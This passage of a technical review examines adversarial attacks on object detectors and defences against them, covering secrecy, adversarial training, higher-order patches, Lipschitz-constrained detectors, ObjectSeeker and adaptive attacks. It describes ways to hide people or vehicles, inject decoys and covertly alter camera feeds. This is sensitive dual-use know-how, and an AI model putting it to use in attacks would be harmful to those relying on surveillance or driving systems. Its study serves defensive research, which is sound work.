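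Accuracy fell most on small objects. With two surrogates, the ResNet-101 version of Faster R-CNN lost 27.2 percent of its mAP on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 13.5 percent on those larger than 96 by 96. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the effect of random noise by object size, so we can't rule out that small objects are more sensitive to any disturbance.

### How much secrecy protects

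The DETR results suggest that keeping a detector secret protects it very little if the attacker can guess its family. Attacks built on a related model did nearly as much damage as attacks built on the target's own weights. A company that builds its product on a public detector therefore gives attackers a good surrogate. Secrecy seems to help more when the attacker doesn't know what kind of detector the target is, since attacks built on even four surrogates lowered the newest detectors' mAP by only 6 to 14 percent. The tests on production cars, where nearly all the transferred patterns failed, also suggest that an unfamiliar model is hard to fool.

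Zhang and colleagues argue instead that real attackers face obstacles that laboratory tests remove. They consider a military setting in which one side tries to hide a valuable vehicle from the other's aircraft. They printed adversarial patches, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). Their tests assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of all three detectors.

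The patches reduced detection almost to zero on a computer. Printed patches still confused the detectors at about 100 feet (30 metres), where the software mistook the Jeep for two separate objects. They stopped working above that height because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from aircraft at realistic distances would take patches at least the size of football fields.

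The 100-foot limit doesn't always apply. In the tests on cars described earlier, printed patches seemed to work from 40 and 60 metres up. Whether a pattern works depends on how many pixels it covers in the image, which depends on the lens and the sensor as well as the distance. Distance isn't a problem for a shirt a few metres from a street camera.

Zhang and colleagues also left decoys out of their study. In the tests on YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, adding a false detection was far easier than removing a real one, so the RAND assessment may omit the easier kind of attack. An opponent could fill the screen with false vehicles and waste the time of the people who check the alerts.

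To change the pixels of a digital image, the attacker has to get into the network, and Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who has done so can also launch more destructive attacks. Given such access, ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical than adversarial examples, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

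These arguments hold for an attacker who only wants to do damage. But switching off a camera alerts its owner, while subtly altered images may not. Zhang and colleagues themselves mention that an intruder could remain in the network while manipulating data this way. A device on the cable between camera and computer needs no network access.

Trying to keep a model secret can also make it worse. Zhang and colleagues considered splitting the training data into three parts, training a model on each and keeping two in reserve in case someone steals the first. Each model then learns from less data, and under the same black-box attack, these models were 10 to 12 percent accurate, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on everything. Scrambling the pixels by a secret method before classification made attacks much less effective but lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percent.

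Secrecy is also harder to keep for a product than for a military system. Anyone can buy a car or a camera and test patterns on it without being noticed. The noRecognition project worked on a detector extracted from a real camera, and such extraction gives an attacker the weights.

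## Retraining the detector against the attacker (2024–2026)

Secrecy protects a detector only partly, so developers also try to make the detector harder to fool. Their most common method is adversarial training, in which they attack the detector during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the average loss small even after an attacker has altered each image as harmfully as the rules allow:

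$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the first section. In practice, the developer runs a few steps of PGD on every training image and then updates the weights using the altered images. With ten steps of PGD, each update takes eleven forward and backward passes instead of one, so training takes about eleven times as long.

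The protection depends on how well the inner search finds the worst perturbation. If PGD finds a perturbation with a loss of 2 when the worst one has a loss of 5, training may lower the loss on the first without changing the loss on the second. *LipSSD* notes that adversarial training for detectors usually relies on one attack, one size limit and one loss, so the robustness may not carry over to other attacks.

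The inner search is harder for detectors because the same pixel change can raise one part of the loss and lower another. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one level raises the classification loss by 0.6 and lowers the box-position loss by 0.5. An attack on the combined loss brightens the pixel and raises the total by only 0.1. An attack on the classification loss alone gains 0.6 from the same change, while an attack on the box-position loss alone gains 0.5 by darkening the pixel. Zhang and Wang's 2019 method therefore generates its training images by attacking the two losses separately.

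Training a detector to resist attacks also lowers its accuracy on clean images. *LipSSD* reports that an ordinary SSD scored 78.7 percent mAP on PASCAL VOC, while an SSD trained with Zhang and Wang's method scored 64.1. Under a vanishing attack, the trained detector scored 33.1 percent and the ordinary one 0.9. Clean accuracy probably falls because faint noise can easily change some of the cues that help to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, so the detector has to learn to do without them.

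*IPG* (2025) points out that developers have to train the detector on patches of many sizes and shapes, so both generating the patches and training take longer.

### Six rounds of patches

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested what happens when attacker and defender keep responding to each other. They started with an ordinary YOLOv10b detector (order 0) and optimised a patch that hides people from it (order 1). They then trained the detector on COCO images with that patch pasted onto people, which gave an order-1 detector. A patch optimised against this detector has order 2, and so on, up to order-5 detectors and order-6 patches.

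The patches were made in much the same way as the printed patterns that hide people from detectors. During training, each person in the pictures had a one-in-four chance of carrying a patch. If that chance is too high, the detector may learn to treat the patch as part of a person and report people who aren't there.

The researchers ran the experiment in four versions. They made either one or three new training patches per round, and trained the detector on either only the latest patches or all the patches so far.

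For the tests, Bayer and colleagues optimised four more patches of each order, which no detector had seen in training. They pasted these onto about half of the people in COCO's validation images and sometimes also onto random places. The ordinary detector's AP for people, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 when grey squares replaced the patches. The researchers measured each patch's effect against the grey-square score to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the body.

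When each round added one new patch and the detector trained only on the latest one, the test patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at most. Every hardened detector resisted patches of order 1 better than the ordinary detector did, but patches of higher orders did more damage on average.

With three new patches per round, each detector performed better against patches from its own round. But the next detector, trained only on newer patches, did worse on the older ones, so much of the protection lasted only one round. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set prevented this. Even then, patches optimised against the hardened detectors pushed AP below the grey-square level, and Bayer and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone is not enough.

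This conclusion applies to a form of adversarial training that needs relatively little computation. In the min-max formula, the attacker responds to every change in the weights. In this experiment, the attacker responded only after the detector had gone through the training set 100 times, and even the most heavily trained detector had seen just 15 patches. One patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise on a fast consumer graphics card, so a round with three training patches and four test patches took about 24.5 hours before any retraining. The training patches were also 75 to 90 percent as wide as the shorter side of a person's box, while those in the main test were half as wide as that side. A detector trained on more patches of the right size might have done better.

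The hardened detectors lost almost no accuracy on clean images, with an AP of 0.58 or 0.59. Their loss was much smaller than SSD's 14.6 points, perhaps because most people in the training images carried no patch and the few patches were fixed.

### Do later patches work on other detectors?

Bayer and colleagues also tested the patches on 21 other YOLO detectors, none of them hardened. When the training set kept all earlier patches, higher-order patches tended to transfer better, though transfer rose and fell from one order to the next. When the training set contained only the latest patches, higher-order patches tended to transfer less well, especially with three patches per round, though order 2 patches were still clearly stronger than order 1 patches. Bayer and colleagues write in their summary that higher-order patches generalise better, but this holds consistently only for the versions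 that kept the earlier patches.

A detector trained on all earlier patches may no longer respond to simple patterns, so the next search has to exploit features that many detectors share. That would explain the better transfer, but the experiment did not test it. All 21 detectors were YOLO models trained on COCO, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to other detector families.

Among the versions that kept earlier patches, the one with three patches per round had the more accurate hardened detectors, and Bayer and colleagues wanted to know whether this was because its patches were weaker. When transferred to the 21 other detectors, its patches of orders 3, 4 and 6 led to a lower AP than those from the one-patch version. A lower AP means a stronger attack, but the researchers misread it as a sign of weaker patches. If the figures are as described, the hardened detectors really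 were more robust.

### Attacks and training mixes under one protocol

Papers on attacks and defences use different datasets, measures and limits, so their results are hard to compare. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, therefore ran four attacks on seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on PASCAL VOC 2007. They left out patches and physical attacks.

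EBAD and CAA try to change labels, and Phantom Sponges adds false boxes. The fourth attack, Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD), weakens the most important features inside the network and strengthens those around them. The table gives the percentage of clean mAP each detector lost. EBAD used the weights of both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

| Detector | Clean mAP | EBAD | OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | OSFD, built on Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
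|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

OSFD transferred far better than the attacks Nguyen and colleagues compared, so keeping a detector secret protects it less than their results suggested. But OSFD takes 44 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

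Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer detectors. Their results support this for DINO but not for transformers in general, since DETR lost about 90 percent of its mAP to OSFD. DINO also lost more mAP when the attacker's surrogate was a Mask R-CNN that, like DINO, had a Swin transformer backbone. Some of DINO's resistance may therefore come from the lack of a closely related surrogate.

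The benchmark also shows that a limit on pixel changes can be a misleading guide to how visible an attack is. OSFD changed pixel values by at most 7 levels out of 255, and one version of EBAD changed them by up to 10. But OSFD's images were further from the originals on LPIPS (0.20 compared with 0.11), which measures visible difference using a trained network's features. Winter and colleagues left AFOG out of the benchmark because its perturbations did not survive resizing. AFOG lowered DETR's mAP to 13.23 percent, but the score rose to 66.56 percent when they returned the altered images to their original size.

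They then continued training YOLOv3 on VOC images altered with these attacks. The table gives its mAP in percent. The training and test images shown here used a strength setting of 30 for CAA and a limit of 50 for EBAD, which makes EBAD's changes easy to see.

| Training images | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
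| Clean | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on OSFD alone left the detector fairly weak against EBAD. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised its score against EBAD by 11.3 points and lowered its score on clean images by only half a point. Training on the mix also worked better against CAA, which the mix did not contain, than training on either attack alone. Winter and colleagues think the combination works because OSFD disturbs both positions and labels while EBAD concentrates on labels.

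The same mix worked on Faster R-CNN, where it raised the score against EBAD from 51.5 to 62.1 percent and lowered the score against OSFD from 67.4 to 65.8. The drop in score on clean images was larger. Faster R-CNN scored 80.4 percent after further training on clean images and 74.3 after training on the mix.

Winter and colleagues recommend altering every training image. When YOLOv3 was trained against the CAA attack, altering a quarter of the images instead of all of them lowered its score against a different attack, OSFD, from 53.0 to 23.0 percent. When it was trained against OSFD itself, the same change lowered that score only from 69.1 to 64.1 percent. Altering every image therefore seems to matter most when the developer doesn't know which attack to expect.

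### Limiting how far the scores can move

A Lipschitz constraint makes a network less sensitive to every small change, whichever attack produces it. A network $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le K\, \|\delta\|_2$$

for every image $x$ and change $\delta$. Suppose $K$ is 1, and the logits for a box are 3.0 for "car" and 1.0 for "background". A change of length $d$ can narrow the gap between two outputs by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$, so the attacker needs a change of length at least 2/√2 = 1.41 to make "background" win. If $K$ were 100, a change of length 0.014 might be enough.

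The constants of successive layers multiply, so twenty layers with a constant of 1.1 each could stretch a change by a factor of 6.7. *LipSSD* therefore rebuilds SSD from layers with a constant of 1, apart from one pooling layer with a constant of 3. For a convolution, the constant is the largest singular value of the matrix that represents it. The method also keeps the other singular values close to 1, because gradients would otherwise shrink from layer to layer, making the network hard to train.

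The constraint bounds the class scores but not the box positions, because it does not apply to the part of the network that predicts positions. The confidence threshold and NMS also work as before. LipSSD therefore does not guarantee that any particular pedestrian stays detected, and its paper does not present it as a certified detector. The evidence for its robustness comes from tests, as it does for adversarial training.

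The table gives mAP in percent for the ordinary SSD, for LipSSD and for SLipSSD, a variant with a looser constraint. KITTI contains driving scenes and LARD contains simulated views of runways. The limit is the largest permitted length of the whole perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2$, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset and limit | Detector | Clean | Vanishing attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
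| PASCAL VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 19.5 | 7.0 |
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 37.4 | 25.7 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 32.7 | 20.9 |
| KITTI, 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 76.3 | 67.2 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 73.6 |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 16.0 | not tested |
| LARD, 1 | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 24.4 | not tested |
| LARD, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 47.7 | not tested |

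LipSSD lost 22.1 points of clean accuracy on VOC, 3.0 on KITTI and 0.3 on LARD. VOC has 20 classes, KITTI has three and LARD has one, so the constraint may reduce accuracy more when the detector has to distinguish many kinds of object. The constrained network also can't start from an ordinary pretrained backbone, which may hurt accuracy more on a varied dataset.

These perturbations are very faint. A length of 3 on VOC's 300-by-300-pixel images corresponds to a typical change of about 1.5 levels out of 255. A length of 1 on KITTI's images, enlarged to 1024 by 1024, corresponds to about 0.14 levels. TOG's usual limit of eight levels per pixel value would allow a length of about 16 on the VOC images. At a length of 3 on KITTI, LipSSD still scored 64.9 percent under the vanishing attack, while SSD fell to 1.6 percent.

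The constraint also works well with adversarial training. At a limit of 5 on VOC, an adversarially trained SLipSSD scored 53.7 percent under a mislabelling attack, compared with 38.4 for the adversarially trained SSD. It did slightly worse on the two attacks used in training and better on the four others. Its clean score was 61.2, about three points lower. Training a LipSSD takes about twice as long as training an SSD, but the trained detector runs at normal speed.

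Some defences come with a proof. Median smoothing, for example, runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of the results. This guarantees a limit on how much a perturbation up to a set length can change the labels and box positions. *LipSSD* reports that the original work on median smoothing used 2,000 runs for one detection, which would take about 34 seconds at SSD's original speed of 59 frames per second.

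A limit on the length of the perturbation is of little use against patches. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels that changes each value by 0.5 has a length of about 35, far beyond any limit tested here.

### Covering half the picture

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is a defence against patches that hide objects. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it covers one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. It also runs the detector on the whole image.

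Suppose an image is 400 pixels high, with horizontal lines at heights 100, 200 and 300, counted from the top. The top of a woman's head is at 80, her feet are at 320, and a patch on her chest runs from 130 to 190. Covering everything above the line at 200 removes the whole patch and leaves her legs visible. If the detector recognises a person from the legs, no pattern on the patch can prevent this, because the detector never receives the patch's pixels. But a patch from 130 to 290 crosses the line at 200. Removing all of it means covering everything below the line at 100, which leaves only the top of her head, or everything above the line at 300, which leaves only her feet.

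On clean images, ObjectSeeker detects most objects several times, in the whole image and in half-covered copies of it. It drops any box from a half-covered copy that duplicates one from the whole image, and merges the boxes that remain. If a patch hides a woman from the detector in the whole image, a box around her legs from a half-covered copy has no duplicate there, so ObjectSeeker keeps it.

ObjectSeeker's certification procedure checks an object in a labelled test image against a specified attacker, for example one who may place a single square patch covering 1 percent of the pixels anywhere in the image. The check covers every patch that attacker could use. If the object passes, ObjectSeeker is guaranteed to return at least one box that has the correct label and covers more than a set share of the object, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

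The box may be much too small, as with the woman's legs, and the guarantee doesn't cover false boxes or a second patch. The procedure also needs the object's true box, so it can measure what share of test objects the guarantee applies to, but a car can't use it to check whether the guarantee applies to the pedestrian in front of it.

Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker reduced performance on clean images by only about 1 percent. An earlier defence, DetectorGuard, could certify about 30 percent of objects in VOC and 10 percent in COCO, even when the patch was far from the object. ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many, a gain of about 10 to 40 percentage points, but still left many objects without a guarantee. It also needs more computation, because three horizontal and three vertical lines give 12 half-covered images, so the detector runs 13 times per frame.

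### Attacks that take the defence into account

A defence without a proof can look stronger than it is if researchers test it only with attacks designed for the undefended detector. An adaptive attack includes the defence in its search. If a defence looks for suspicious regions and removes them, the attacker can solve

$$\min_{\delta} \; L_{\text{hide}}(\delta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{found}}(\delta)$$

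where $L_{\text{hide}}$ is small when the detector misses the object and $L_{\text{found}}$ is small when the defence misses the patch. One defence, LGS, smooths regions where neighbouring pixels differ strongly, so an attacker can search for a smoother patch. Motion checks in trackers have the same weakness.

In the YOLOv10 experiment, patches optimised against hardened detectors revealed the weakness of adversarial training. The training would have looked successful if the researchers had tested only patches of order 1, which they had optimised against the ordinary detector.

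*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences on 11 detectors. The main test used patches optimised against the detectors but not the defences. Without a defence, the detectors' AP for people averaged 30.74 percent. NutNet, which uses a generative model to find regions that look unlike ordinary images, raised it to 76.53 percent. But adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the existing defences. The defences that held up relatively well used complex or random models, or relied on properties common to all patches.

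Averages can hide a defence's weaknesses even without adaptive attacks. Zmask had an average AP of 56.71 percent but a worst-case AP of 6.43 percent, compared with a worst case of 55.79 percent for NutNet. Zheng and colleagues also found that NAPGuard located patches most accurately but did not protect the detectors best. Measuring how well a defence finds patches is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well the detector works afterwards.

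The scores in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues may also be too high. The YOLOv3 they trained on strong EBAD images scored 68.7 percent on clean images and 70.0 percent on images altered by a weaker EBAD. An attack computed against that detector would be unlikely to improve its score, which suggests that they computed the test images against the original YOLOv3. Further training on clean photographs also raised the score against the weaker EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7 percent. Winter and colleagues attribute this to training on photographs similar to the test set, but the attack may also have weakened because the detector's weights had changed. Their comparison of training mixes is still useful because they tested every mix against the same kinds of attack, but an attacker with the retrained detector's weights could probably lower the scores further.

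The tests of LipSSD were stricter because they used white-box attacks on the defended detectors, with 40 to 100 iterations. These attacks all follow gradients, so a defence can defeat them by making its gradients unhelpful, even though adversarial images still exist. LipSSD's layers largely preserve the size of gradients, which makes this problem less likely. An attack that uses only the detector's outputs, such as Square Attack, would be a good additional check.
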